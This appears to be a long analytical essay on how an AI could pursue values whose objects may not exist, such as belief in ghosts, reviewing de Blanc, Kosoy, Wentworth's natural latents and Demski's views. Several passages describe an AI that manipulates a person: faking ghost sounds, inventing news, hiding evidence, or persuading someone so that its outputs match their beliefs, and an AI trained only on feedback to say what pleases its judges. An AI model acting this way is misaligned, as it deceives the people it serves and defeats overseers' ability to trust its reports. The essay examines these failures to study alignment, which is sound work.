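Combining Carla's u′ with the AI's predictions can also give an answer that neither Carla nor the AI would accept. Carla thinks that incense makes ghosts happy with probability 0.8. If happy ghosts are equally quiet whatever made them happy, she should expect about 74% of nights with incense to be quiet. The ghosts would be happy with probability 0.90 on quiet nights and 0.51 on creaking nights, and the weighted average of these is again 0.8.

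The AI, however, knows that incense has no effect on hinges and expects only half the nights to be quiet. If it combines this forecast with Carla's conclusions, it gets

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.51

or about 0.7. Carla believes 0.8. If she knew that incense never changes how often the house creaks, she might revise her view of incense much more drastically, or start to doubt that ghosts have anything to do with the noise. The figure of 0.7 reflects neither position.

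The remedy is for the AI to extrapolate Carla's beliefs before calculating u′, by working out what she would believe if she knew what it knows about the hinges. If the extrapolated Carla accepts all of the AI's predictions about what she will observe, both parts of the calculation use the same forecast and Wentworth's identity holds exactly.

#### What the AI can add

A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* asked how an AI that shares a person's prior could ever do better than that person. The reviewer's answer was that the AI can observe and do things that the person cannot, such as use a programmable computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses. An AI that relies on Carla's beliefs could, for example, record every sound in the house for ten years and compare the results with the dates on which she burned incense.

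That would help only if she thinks ghosts' moods affect something the AI can detect. If she thinks ghosts never leave any trace, u′(o, a) does not depend on what the AI observes about them, and better instruments would not improve its estimate of their mood. The AI would have only her beliefs about which actions please them. This is probably the worst case the commenter had in mind.

### Demski's objection

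Demski replied that the proposal seems right only for people who would keep believing in ghosts despite all evidence. Other people would stop believing once they had learned enough, so an AI acting on their extrapolated beliefs would not keep trying to please ghosts. He still agreed with the commenter that it might be possible to do something for either kind of person.

The objection has force because the incense calculation has only one answer for a dogmatic believer. If Carla's p is exactly 1 and no evidence can change it, the net gain is 49 whether the AI uses her present belief, her extrapolated belief or the supposition that ghosts are real. For anyone else, these policies can lead to different actions, so the AI has to choose between them.

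The proposal still makes sense for a person who is open to evidence, though Demski is right that it rarely calls for much effort on that person's behalf. Carla can keep her conditional beliefs about ghosts after she stops believing in ghosts, although evidence may change them. The AI can still weigh what ghosts would want by a small p and choose an action. It will usually do little or nothing for them, as the deflationary view recommends, but it may make free offerings and occasionally do more if the stakes are high.

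Dogmatic believers may be harder to extrapolate than the calculation implies. Yudkowsky considers a version of Fred who refuses to admit that the diamond might be in box B and also refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong. This Fred would still be indignant and bewildered to find box A empty. Yudkowsky calls Fred's volition "muddled", his term for a wish that contradicts itself, rather than concluding that Fred simply wants box A. When a muddled or unpredictable extrapolation becomes too chaotic, he thinks an AI at an early stage should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

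A dogmatic Carla might be muddled in the same way. She might insist that ghosts exist and refuse to say what the AI should do if they do not, yet be horrified to learn that her savings had gone to nobody. An AI that set p to 1 on her behalf would ignore part of what she wants. The comparison is not exact, because Fred can open his box and find it empty, while Carla may never see anything she would accept as proof that there are no ghosts. If she would have no regrets, her wish is not muddled, and the AI has a stronger case for doing as she asks.

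The proposal has most trouble with the person Demski was thinking of, whose honesty and family duties depend on the ghosts of their ancestors. The person's beliefs about what the ancestors would enjoy can help an AI choose an offering, but the AI cannot use them to work out whether the person should still value honesty if there are no ghosts. For that, it would have to extrapolate the person's values as well as their beliefs about ghosts.

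Yudkowsky illustrates this with another story, in which Fred hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who will not hate anyone. The AI extrapolates Fred's development and predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will deepen over the years, even after he realises that celestial beings are a myth. The AI can therefore treat the wish as Fred's own, although he first expressed it in terms of something that does not exist. It might similarly predict that Demski's ancestor worshipper would go on valuing honesty.

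Yudkowsky stipulates that Fred's wish survives, and Fred has no reason to object to the extrapolation. Demski's person does not trust their own predicted reaction, so a correct prediction is not enough. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by requiring the extrapolation to count only the desires the person would want counted. The AI would then need to know how the person thinks their values ought to change, and different ways of asking might lead to different answers.

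## The view that values should be translated into the AI's own model

An AI that relies on Carla's extrapolated beliefs evaluates its actions inside her picture of the world, because the ghosts exist only there. Wentworth would prefer to translate her utility function into the AI's model. The AI would look for variables in its own model that correspond to the ones Carla cares about, and use them as the function's inputs. It could then plan with its better predictions and still pursue what she values, provided it had matched the variables correctly.

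Demski did not expect anyone to find a general method for matching variables between models. He also thought alignment might not need one, because people have their own preferences about what should happen when their concepts fail. Wentworth replied that a general method is probably possible if it can report an error, rather than return a wrong match, when nothing in the AI's model corresponds to a variable.

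A phone's address book shows why the difference matters. If someone tries to call Anna Berg and she is not in it, the phone can display "no such contact", or it can dial Annika Berger because her name is the closest. The message wastes a few seconds, but the call could do much more harm, especially if the caller starts talking before noticing the mistake.

Wentworth thinks ghosts are a clear case where the translation should return an error. He expects such cases to be fairly rare, because he thinks many human concepts are "natural abstractions", patterns that very different minds would pick out, as an alien would pick out trees. But he concedes that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors. If the translation returns an error for ghosts, an AI could drop them from Carla's utility function, fall back on her extrapolated beliefs or ask her what to do, and the translation method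 does not determine which it should do.

Another reader thought the matching would be easy because an advanced AI would understand English, so people could pick out the right variable by describing what they mean. Wentworth answered that an AI can understand a request perfectly without pursuing it. He imagined an AI trained to get a button pressed, whose user promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may know what the user intends and still hand over a design with side effects that the user will not notice until afterwards. Its designers need to know which of its internal variables corresponds to what the user wants, so that they can direct the AI at that variable.

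Training an AI on human writing creates a further difficulty with ghosts. The AI will have read thousands of ghost stories and will almost certainly have some internal variable for "ghost" that summarises what people write about them. A search for a match could easily find that variable, but this would not show that ghosts exist.

### De Blanc's map between two models

The earliest formal attempt at translation concerns a single agent whose model of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers an agent that uses classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts a quantum model, which may not include atoms at all, it no longer has a way to evaluate anything.

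Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory input, which stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the agent might manipulate its input. Demski's bridge-building AI, for example, could play a video to its camera.

De Blanc's own method applies to simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the hidden state changes and the new state produces a sensor reading. Both the change and the reading are probabilistic. Let O₀ be the old model, in which the agent's utility function U makes sense, and O₁ the new one. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of O₁ to those of O₀. The map may send one new state to several old ones with different probabilities. The agent then values each new state at the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

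To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. A good pair of maps should let each model stand in for the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, for example, the agent could translate its current state into the old model, work out the effect of the action there and translate the result back. De Blanc measures the errors in such predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. He then picks the maps that minimise the total

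Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here Tˣ is the table of probabilities for how action x changes the state, A is the table of probabilities for sensor readings, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. (The sensor terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each of them, which makes the sizes of the tables incompatible.)

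#### The corridor

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

A simple search for the best maps, starting from random values and improving them step by step, gave different answers on different runs. In the best of ten runs, φ matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one. It sent the second square to the old second square, the fourth to the old third, and the new middle square to each of the old inner squares with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end therefore gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.

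The match is less exact in the middle. If the agent translates the new middle square into the old model and back, it returns to the same square only 28% of the time and otherwise almost always lands on a neighbouring one. This does no harm to an agent that wants to be at the end. An agent whose goal had been the third of the four old squares would now value the fourth square of the new model at 1 and the middle one at about 0.5, which also seems reasonable.

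#### The ghost and the damp door

The method does worse with ghosts. Suppose Carla's model of her house has two hidden states, a content ghost and a restless ghost. The ghost's mood stays the same from one night to the next with probability 0.9. The house is quiet with probability 0.9 if the ghost is content and 0.2 if it is restless. The AI's model has a wooden door instead of a ghost, and the door is either dry or swollen with damp. The probabilities are the same, with a dry door in place of a content ghost and a swollen door in place of a restless one.

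If waiting is the only action, matching "content" with "dry" reduces de Blanc's total to zero, the best possible score. An AI using this map would buy a dehumidifier and count the ghost as content.

This follows from one of de Blanc's requirements, that φ should depend only on the structure of the models and not on the labels given to their states. The requirement is sensible for corridors, where the agent's name for a square should not matter. But it also means the method cannot distinguish a ghost from a damp door if they behave the same way.

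They will usually behave differently somewhere. Suppose Carla also thinks that incense leaves the ghost content with probability 0.8, whatever its mood was before. The AI knows that incense does nothing to the door, so tomorrow's door still depends on today's. No map can now make the two models agree exactly, so the lowest possible total is above zero. An AI could report an error whenever the total exceeded some limit. De Blanc's procedure has no such limit, so it always returns the best map it finds. It is unclear where a limit should go. His corridor map was also imperfect, and a useful limit would have to accept that map while rejecting the one for the ghost.

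De Blanc called his method ad hoc, noted that it is too slow for large models and hoped that others would improve on it.

#### When two models with the same predictions have nothing in common

Two models may lack a structural match even if they predict exactly the same observations. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows this for transducers, a family of hidden-state models that includes de Blanc's. It compares them using maps called homomorphisms, which can merge several states into one as long as they preserve how the model behaves from one step to the next. An approximate homomorphism preserves this behavior within some margin of error.

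Cifuentes proves that some simple patterns of behaviour can come from different transducers with no approximate homomorphism between them. The AI and Carla could therefore agree about everything either of them will ever observe and still have models that cannot be matched in this way, even approximately. The result does not rule out every map that de Blanc would consider, because Cifuentes's maps send each state to exactly one state in the other model, while de Blanc's can divide a state among several.

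The results are more encouraging for restricted kinds of model. In a predictive transducer, the last state, the action and the observation determine the next state. Every pattern of behaviour has a unique smallest predictive transducer, and all larger ones with the same behaviour reduce to it. Cifuentes shows that, under mild conditions, this remains approximately true when the models' predictions differ slightly, as those of two separately trained AIs would. He takes this as theoretical support for the idea that AI systems converge on similar internal representations, assuming they contain models of this kind.

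But the smallest model leaves out anything that doesn't affect observations. One of Cifuentes's examples is a system that outputs 0 and 1 in turn while the agent chooses "continue" and pauses when the agent chooses "stay". A model with four states produces this behaviour, but so does one with two, and the reduction merges the four states in pairs. Suppose Carla believes that the ghost is happy in one of the four states and miserable in the state that the reduction merges with it. The two are a single state in the smaller model, so her utility function can't assign them different values.

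That would at least give the AI a definite reason to report an error, because two states that Carla values differently have become one. The AI would also report an error for the customer whose names may or may not be on a plaque in deep space, because the customer will never observe the difference, even though there is a fact about what is on the plaque.

### Kosoy's fixed model

De Blanc's agent discovers a better model and then has to work out what its goal means in that model. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of learning agents, proposed in a review of *The Pointers Problem* that the translations should be in place from the start. She argued that because people learn, a person's world model should be treated as a prior over many hypotheses, and the utility function then has to make sense under every one of them.

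Her proposal has two layers. The lower one is a fixed ontological model. It has a set of states, a reward function r that gives each state a number, and a rule for how the states can change. The rule permits a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than specifying a single one, so that many different worlds can fit it.

The upper layer consists of the hypotheses. Each one has its own states and a more specific rule for how they change, together with an interpretation map i from its states to those of the ontological model. The map has to send the hypothesis's starting state to the ontological model's starting state, and every change in the hypothesis must correspond to a change that the ontological model permits. The reward for a state s of the hypothesis is then

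r(i(s))

This has the same form as de Blanc's translated utility, but here the map is part of the hypothesis. A gardener who values healthy plants might have an ontological model in which plants are healthy or sick. One hypothesis explains their condition by humours and another by cells, and each includes a map from its own states to "healthy" or "sick". The gardener can therefore switch from the first hypothesis to the second and still know what they want.

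The implication for ghosts depends on which states the fixed model contains. If Carla's model has the states "happy ghosts", "unhappy ghosts" and "no ghosts", a hypothesis about timber and hinges can map all its states to "no ghosts". This causes no crisis, because Carla's values already cover a world without ghosts. But r must still include a number for "no ghosts", which the conditional reading of her wish did not provide.

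A problem arises if the fixed model contains only happy and unhappy ghosts. If no interpretation map fits a hypothesis without ghosts, that hypothesis is not in the prior, and Carla could never come to believe it. If the rule is loose enough for a map to fit, the hypothesis is included, but its physical states then represent the moods of ghosts.

Suppose the only physical states are dry timber and damp timber, and the fixed model lets ghosts' moods change in any way after the start. Four interpretations are possible:

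| Interpretation | Dry timber means | Damp timber means | Weight in the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always happy | happy | happy | 0.40 |
| Always unhappy | unhappy | unhappy | 0.40 |
| Ghosts like it dry | happy | unhappy | 0.15 |
| Ghosts like it damp | unhappy | happy | 0.05 |

If happy ghosts are worth 100 units and unhappy ones 0, drying the timber gains 100 units under the third interpretation in the table and loses 100 under the fourth. The expected gain is 15 − 5, or 10 units. All four interpretations make the same predictions, so no evidence can change this figure, and the AI would go on drying timber because of weights that nobody could check.

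Kosoy acknowledges that her model leaves open what an agent can hope to learn when hypotheses differ in reward but not in what anyone would observe. Her fixed model also never produces an error. For someone who could not imagine a world without ghosts, it interprets every world as containing ghosts, so it describes a completely certain believer quite well. It is less accurate for someone who could lose the concept of ghosts, because the layer that Kosoy keeps fixed would then have to change.

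### Natural latents

Wentworth instead worked with David Lorell to look for variables that one agent can be sure of finding in another agent's model without knowing anything about that model's internal workings. In *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), two agents, Alice and Bob, observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probabilities to what they will see there. They may explain their observations with completely different latent variables, and they may disagree about the rest of the world.

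A natural latent has to meet two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once an agent knows the latent variable, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. The variable accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy.** An agent can work out the latent variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas approximately meets both conditions. Measuring any small region gives the temperature of the whole gas, and once the temperature is known, the motions of molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about the motions of molecules in a distant region.

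The central theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. If Alice's variable can be read from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, the two parts share that information. Bob's variable accounts for everything they share, so it must include that information. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is therefore a function of whatever variable Bob uses to explain the connection between X₁ and X₂.

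Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁. Bob might instead use X₂, so her variable must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition. An earlier version of the theory used latent variables that retained some randomness, and according to the post introducing *Natural Latents*, its guarantees came with a confusing caveat throughout.

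#### A coin of unknown bias

In the paper's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and at first considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips.

Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result nearly satisfies redundancy, because both batches will usually have the same majority. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so only biases within 0.03 of one half leave much doubt about the majority. These biases make up about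 6% of the range, so the average uncertainty is roughly 6% of one bit, or 0.06 bits.

The theorem allows for such imperfections, and here it guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within twice 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Another agent might never have thought of "bias" and might explain the flips by how the metal is distributed in the coin. As long as that agent's variable made the two batches independent, the variable would determine Carol's majority equally well.

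#### The ghost in two rooms

Carla's ghosts can pass the same test. Let X₁ be recordings of 1,000 nights in her attic, and X₂ recordings of the same nights in her cellar. Suppose she thinks a ghost with a fixed temperament, cheerful or gloomy, explains everything the two recordings have in common, so she expects them to be independent given the temperament. She also thinks a cheerful ghost makes far less noise, so she could tell which kind she has from either recording alone. In her model, the ghost's temperament is then a natural latent, at least approximately.

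The AI expects the same recordings but explains them by the house's timber frame, which is either dry or damp. By the theorem, the state of the timber determines the ghost's temperament, and dry timber corresponds to a cheerful ghost. A method that looked only for natural latents would return this match without any error.

The guarantee covers only the information that the variables carry about the recordings. Carla thinks cheerful ghosts enjoy incense and remember their families, while dry timber does neither. She would also reject the match as soon as the AI acted on it, because a dehumidifier would explain the silence just as oiled hinges do. One reader of the work on natural latents made a similar objection in general terms, arguing that finding a natural latent does not establish which concept a person means if several concepts fit it but work very differently.

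In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) describes related gaps himself. He explains that natural latents settle a good deal about what information a model has to carry, but much less about how to represent it, and little about the laws that connect high-level variables. He calls natural latents a major foothold and says his group's main focus has moved on to finding the next one. The missing laws matter most for Carla, since "incense pleases ghosts" is one of them.

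### Why the conditions cannot decide whether ghosts exist

The natural-latent conditions are necessary only for a guarantee that holds for every model Bob might have. A variable that fails them may still correspond to something in Bob's actual model, so the conditions should not be used as a test for existence that returns an error for every failure. If Alice and Bob learned to think about marriage from the same books, they could understand each other well even if "marriage" is not a natural latent over any two parts of the world.

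A variable can also fail the redundancy condition because there is too little evidence. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, recall that Neptune was once a latent variable. Astronomers inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in September 1846. They could hardly have estimated its position from the orbit of Mars, so the position failed the redundancy condition over those two sets of observations, even though Neptune was as real then as it is now.

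Passing the test does not prove existence either, because the theorem relates one agent's variables to another's. If Carla and her sister both explain the noises by a ghost's temperament, each can translate the other's variable into her own, whether or not the house is haunted. All four combinations are therefore possible:

| | Meets the conditions | Fails the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **There is such a thing** | The temperature of a gas | The names on a plaque in deep space |
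| **There is no such thing** | The temperament of a ghost that explains noises in two rooms | The mood of a ghost that leaves no trace |

Some philosophers might object to the lower left entry because, on their theory of when a mistaken term still refers to something, "the ghost" had referred to the damp timber all along. The conditions do not settle whether it did.

Recent criticism suggests that nobody yet knows how often human values would pass. In *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), someone studying Wentworth and Lorell's work complains that the two keep returning to gases, dogs, trees and biased coins and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness. The post proposes a set of trial concepts that runs from a particular ball called Bluey to monogamy and consciousness. A footnote mentions that some things people value may not exist, but none of the concepts was chosen to test this.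 Readers suggested unicorns, miracles and divinities, which would test more directly whether a method reports errors when it should.

A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* doubts that the approach will work for values even when people value real things. Concepts such as love and humour may be natural only for minds built like ours, and an AI with a different kind of mind might have no use for them. If that is right, errors would be common, and many would involve things people are quite sure exist. An AI that took every error to mean that the thing does not exist would abandon much of what people care about.

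### When the best match is a belief

An AI's model of the world includes people and their beliefs. So even if the AI has no variable for whether ghosts are happy, it may well have one for whether Carla believes they are, and that variable is the most dangerous match a translation method could return.

It is also easy to find. Suppose the AI compares Carla's remarks over 100 evenings with the variables in its own model to identify what she means by "the ghosts are happy." The dryness of the timber agrees with what she says on 74 evenings, and whether anyone burned incense agrees on 70. Her belief about whether the ghosts are happy agrees on 98, since she occasionally misspeaks. If the AI chooses the variable that fits best, it will choose her belief.

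More data would not help. Everything Carla says or does about ghosts depends on what she believes about them, so her belief will nearly always fit her behaviour better than anything outside her head. The same is true of real things, as when Ana's remarks about her friend follow her belief about his happiness even when that belief is wrong. But in his case the AI has another good candidate for what Ana values, the state of his brain, and she would prefer it if someone explained the difference to her. With ghosts, there may be no better candidate than Carla's belief.

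An AI that adopted the wrong match would have a reason to persuade Carla that the ghosts are happy. Drying the timber takes weeks, but the AI could play contented sighs in the attic tonight or tell her that a medium had brought good news. It might also hide anything that could weaken her belief in ghosts, because she has to believe in them to believe that they are happy. Each step would raise the AI's score without giving Carla anything she wanted. Wentworth's distinction between the truth and a person's estimate of it rules this out in principle, but it is difficult to build a method that maintains it.

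#### Training alone cannot exclude it

Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of training an AI to answer questions by honestly reporting what it believes, including about things its developers cannot observe. In one of their examples, an AI reads weather reports that give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers want it to say whether the sun was shining, but they have no measurements of sunshine, so they cannot base their feedback on it directly.

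Such an AI could learn to give either its own best guess or whatever answer people would judge to be true. If the developers' feedback is always correct during training, both ways of answering get perfect scores, so training does not select for honesty. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback. The same ambiguity applies to Demski's bridge-building AI, which might learn "what people labelled as bridge-building".

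The theorem rules out only a guarantee that training will produce an honest agent, so training might still produce one most of the time. The theorem also does not apply to methods that look inside the AI and select a variable there, which is what Wentworth wants translation to do. But the ghost case is harder than the weather case, because the developers could check some of the AI's answers about the weather with an instrument that records sunshine, whereas nobody can check an answer about a ghost's mood. If there are no ghosts, an honest AI would say so, while an AI that had learned to please its judges would tell believers that the ghosts are happy.

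#### Trying to exclude beliefs

The natural-latent conditions offer some protection. Suppose Carla sleeps through most of the 1,000 nights and bases her belief on the few noises she hears. Her belief then explains very little of the correlation between the attic and cellar recordings, so it fails the mediation condition, and an AI that compared the recordings would not choose it.

The protection disappears if the AI compares testimony instead. Let X₁ be everything Carla says about ghosts in a year and X₂ everything her sister says. The sisters agree because they grew up with the same family stories, and anyone who listened to either sister for long enough could reconstruct those stories. The stories are then a natural latent, and "the ghosts are happy" translates into part of their content. Nearly all the evidence about ghosts in an AI's training data is testimony of this kind.

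A rule against matching any variable with something in a person's head would be too strict, because many values are about minds. Ana wants her friend to be happy, and Carla may want her anxious nephew to stop believing that a ghost is angry with him. A narrower rule would forbid the AI to match a variable with the person's own belief about that variable, and require it to report an error if nothing else fits. This would prevent the most obvious mistake, but the AI could still choose a close substitute, such as Carla's calm at bedtime or her sister's belief that the ghosts are happy. Both would fit Carla's remarks almost as well, and the AI could influence both by persuasion.

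Carla could easily reject these substitutes, because she wants more than ghosts that seem happy. She might find it much harder to say what she would want instead if there were no ghosts.

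## The view that the person's own standards for changing their mind should decide

In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Demski argued that what an AI should do about a value whose object doesn't exist depends on the person's own preferences. On his view, no outside rule should decide this for Carla. People have plenty of experience with such cases, because they often revise their beliefs about what exists. Most adults who once believed in Santa stopped believing in him but still celebrate Christmas, and few regret doing either.

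The AI would have to learn how people think they should change their minds, which can differ from how they do change them. Someone may give up a belief because their friends laughed at it, and later decide that this was a bad reason even though the belief was false.

### One hidden cause or five linked symptoms

Demski develops the idea in his version of *The Pointers Problem* using the example of depression, which is a single hidden cause in the people's model but a set of linked symptoms in the AI's model.

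These models can lead to different treatments. Suppose poor sleep ruins concentration, poor concentration lowers mood, and low mood disturbs sleep. In the AI's model, treating the sleep breaks the loop and may relieve every symptom. In the people's model, poor sleep is only an effect of depression, so treating it leaves the cause untouched. An AI that reverted to their model would miss a treatment that works, and one that instead tried to convince people that their depression was gone might not treat anyone.

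Demski calls Wentworth's remedy, translation into the AI's model, close but not quite right. Both want the AI to fail gracefully when there is no good translation, but Demski doubts that the people have any reason to want a translation for its own sake. They want to know whether the AI is dealing with their depression.

They can judge this without understanding the AI's model, by watching what the AI does, examining its design and forming beliefs about whether it is trying to fool them. Demski's criterion is that, in the people's own model, the AI's estimate of the latent variable must correlate robustly with the variable's true value. Correlation with the people's own estimate is not enough, since an AI could achieve that by deceiving them.

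Suppose Ana helps run a support group and thinks half its members are depressed. She thinks her own judgement of each member has a 70% chance of being right. The table compares three AIs that each give a verdict on every member, on the assumption that the first AI's mistakes are independent of Ana's. The last column uses Ana's model as it was before any AI tried to influence her.

| What the AI does | Agrees with Ana | Is right, according to Ana's model |
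|---|---|---|
| Judges each member from their symptoms | 66% | 90% |
| Repeats Ana's judgement | 100% | 70% |
| Persuades Ana that nobody is depressed | 100% | 50% |

Only the first AI improves on Ana's judgement, although it disagrees with her about a third of the time. If she chose an AI by how often it agreed with her, she would reject the best one.

The criterion only requires the AI to give estimates that Ana has good reason to trust. The AI does not have to believe that depression exists, because the "true value" belongs to Ana's model.

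### How a person can trust the AI above themselves

Ana could conclude that the AI is right 90% of the time even though she cannot observe depression directly, because a person who has a concept need not think that they are the best judge of it. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who has also studied philosophy, holds a doctorate in psychology and has just won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better therapies and drugs. Most people would trust this psychiatrist's diagnosis over their own, even if they could not follow the theory.

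Ana can reach the same kind of trust by ordinary updating. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that the AI is right 90% of the time and that it does no better than a coin toss. She also believes that a depressed member will miss the next meeting with probability 0.8, and any other member with probability 0.1. The AI names ten members as depressed. If it is accurate, each of them should miss the meeting with probability

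0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

If the AI is guessing, the probability is 0.45. Eight of the ten miss the meeting. That result is about 11.6 times as likely if the AI is accurate as if it is guessing, so Ana's confidence in its accuracy rises from 50% to 92%. She has not seen anyone's depression or learned how the symptoms interact.

If she then takes the 90% figure for granted, she should side with the AI when they disagree. The AI is right and she is wrong in 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of all cases, while she is right and the AI is wrong in 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%. The AI is therefore right in 79% of their disagreements.

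The word "robustly" matters once the AI starts to act. If it gave every member a lift to the meeting, attendance would stop being evidence of anyone's mood. The AI could also earn Ana's trust dishonestly, for example by naming ten members it knew would be on holiday. The criterion depends on what people believe about the AI, so it protects them only as far as they can find out what the AI is doing. Demski treats manipulation as a separate problem that would remain even if the mismatch between the two models were solved.

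When the criterion is applied to ghosts, the result depends on the believer. Suppose the AI tells Carla that ghosts don't exist. If its record on other questions has convinced her that it is a better judge than she is, she should believe it. If she thinks any AI that denies ghosts must be faulty, it fails the test, and only an AI that shares her belief can pass. Demski accepts that standards of accuracy are subjective in this way. He thinks it is up to people to say what would count as a better model of a hidden variable, because the variable may not objectively exist.

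He also allows that people might not want the AI to track the variable at all. By their own standards, it might be better to drop "depression" and restate their values in other terms. The AI would then need to learn those standards.

### What people do and what they endorse

Demski set out a research programme for this kind of learning in *Learning Normativity* (2020). He uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, or roughly what people mean by "should".

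His main example is language. A child hears speech full of mistakes and still learns to tell them from correct usage. Common usage, native speakers' judgements and the rules in grammar books are all good evidence of what is correct, but each is sometimes wrong. A system that only imitated people would reproduce their spelling mistakes, while one that had learned what they were aiming at could spell better than any of them, and they would recognise the improvement.

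The same distinction applies to a prior. Suppose Carla is unsure whether there is a ghost on the stairs. A creak raises her confidence from 50% to 80% when she is tired, but only to 55% when she is rested. Her tiredness has nothing to do with ghosts, yet she treats the creak as evidence of four to one when tired and about 1.2 to one when rested. An AI that learned her prior from her behaviour would copy both reactions. Under her endorsed prior, the one she would approve on reflection, the creak would have the same weight every night.

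The AI can't simply ask Carla for this prior and treat her answer as final. People do not fully endorse their own reactions, and their considered judgements are reactions too. *Learning Normativity* therefore assumes that any single piece of feedback may be wrong. Demski discusses virtual evidence, a technique that lets a person specify how strong their feedback is without specifying what the AI should conclude. If the AI is 50% confident that one of Carla's inferences was a mistake, and her verdict counts as three-to-one evidence that it was, the AI's confidence rises to 75%. Later evidence can still outweigh her verdict.

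Demski also wants feedback to keep its meaning when the AI's ontology changes. If people have spent years labelling foods as fruit or vegetables, and the AI decides that the distinction is not useful, it should still keep what it learned about food from the labels. This matters a great deal for someone who explains morality through ghosts and may have said "the ancestors would be ashamed" about hundreds of lies, broken promises and unpaid debts. An AI that discarded these remarks because ghosts don't exist would lose most of what the person had taught it about honesty.

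### Three steps for an ancestor worshipper

One commenter on Wentworth's essay asked why the AI should not find out what concepts people have, adjust them in ways that people would endorse on reflection, and then use them. The commenter thought only an extreme sceptic would suppose that almost nothing we care about could survive such an adjustment. People can want more tables, or more happiness, without believing that either belongs to fundamental physics. Demski agreed and said that the problem lay with AI designs that leave these steps out.

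The steps might work as follows for Demski's ancestor worshipper, here called Grace, when the AI has to decide whether to sell her family's land. The AI first has to learn what "pleasing the ancestors" involves for her, including which duties she explains that way and which she would defend on other grounds.

For the second step, the AI can look at how Grace judges changes of mind that have already happened. Her grandparents' generation believed angry ancestors sent fevers. When a clinic opened, they gave up the old remedies but went on tending the graves, and Grace thinks they got this right. Her cousin lost his faith at university and stopped repaying money he owed to relatives. Grace thinks he went wrong, and would think so even if he was right about the ghosts.

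These judgements suggest that a duty should survive if living people still depend on it. People clearly depend on honesty and the repayment of debts, so those duties would survive. The duty to keep the land is harder to judge because, although the family meets there every year, Grace has always said that they keep it for the ancestors.

The AI might also predict what she would actually do. Perhaps she would be so upset in the first month that she would accept any offer. An AI that copied her behaviour would then sell. But she already distrusts her first reaction, so by her own standards the prediction should not settle the matter.

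Grace's opinions about her grandparents and her cousin can favor one way of translating her values over another, which her original values cannot do. A reader of de Blanc's paper on ontological crises gave a simple example. An agent believes that it lives on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and it values each position at its number. It then learns that there are really a hundred positions, ten for each of the old ones. If it translates each new position back into the old model, positions 40 to 49 all have a utility of 4, so moving from 40 to 49 gains nothing. If it instead divides the new number by ten, the same move is worth 0.9. The original utility function does not determine which translation is right. The reader thought that the agent needed "meta-preferences", such as a preference for values that change smoothly, but admitted that naming them does not explain how to construct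 them.

### Whether reflection has a single outcome

If the AI is to follow what Grace would endorse on reflection, it matters whether reflection would lead her to a single answer. Philosophers have debated a similar question about full-information accounts of a person's good, on which what is good for someone is roughly what they would want for themselves if fully informed.

The idea is attractive because better information often improves people's desires. Loeb (1995) gives the example of someone who wants to see a certain man hanged, then learns that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused. But learning that there are no ghosts may change much more than one desire.

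*Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) begins with choices that would turn us into different people, such as the choice between a religious and a secular life. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, finds two main arguments in it. First, a person may have no reason to care what their fully informed self wants. For instance, the informed self needs empathy to understand how tactless remarks affect others, and a person who has none may be unmoved by its advice. Second, no single adviser could appreciate every possible life. A life of close attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity each require a certain kind of person. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left with which to prefer one.

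In Grace's case, the adviser would have to know what it is like to feel watched over by one's grandparents and what it is like to find that idea faintly absurd. It's hard to imagine one person fully feeling both.

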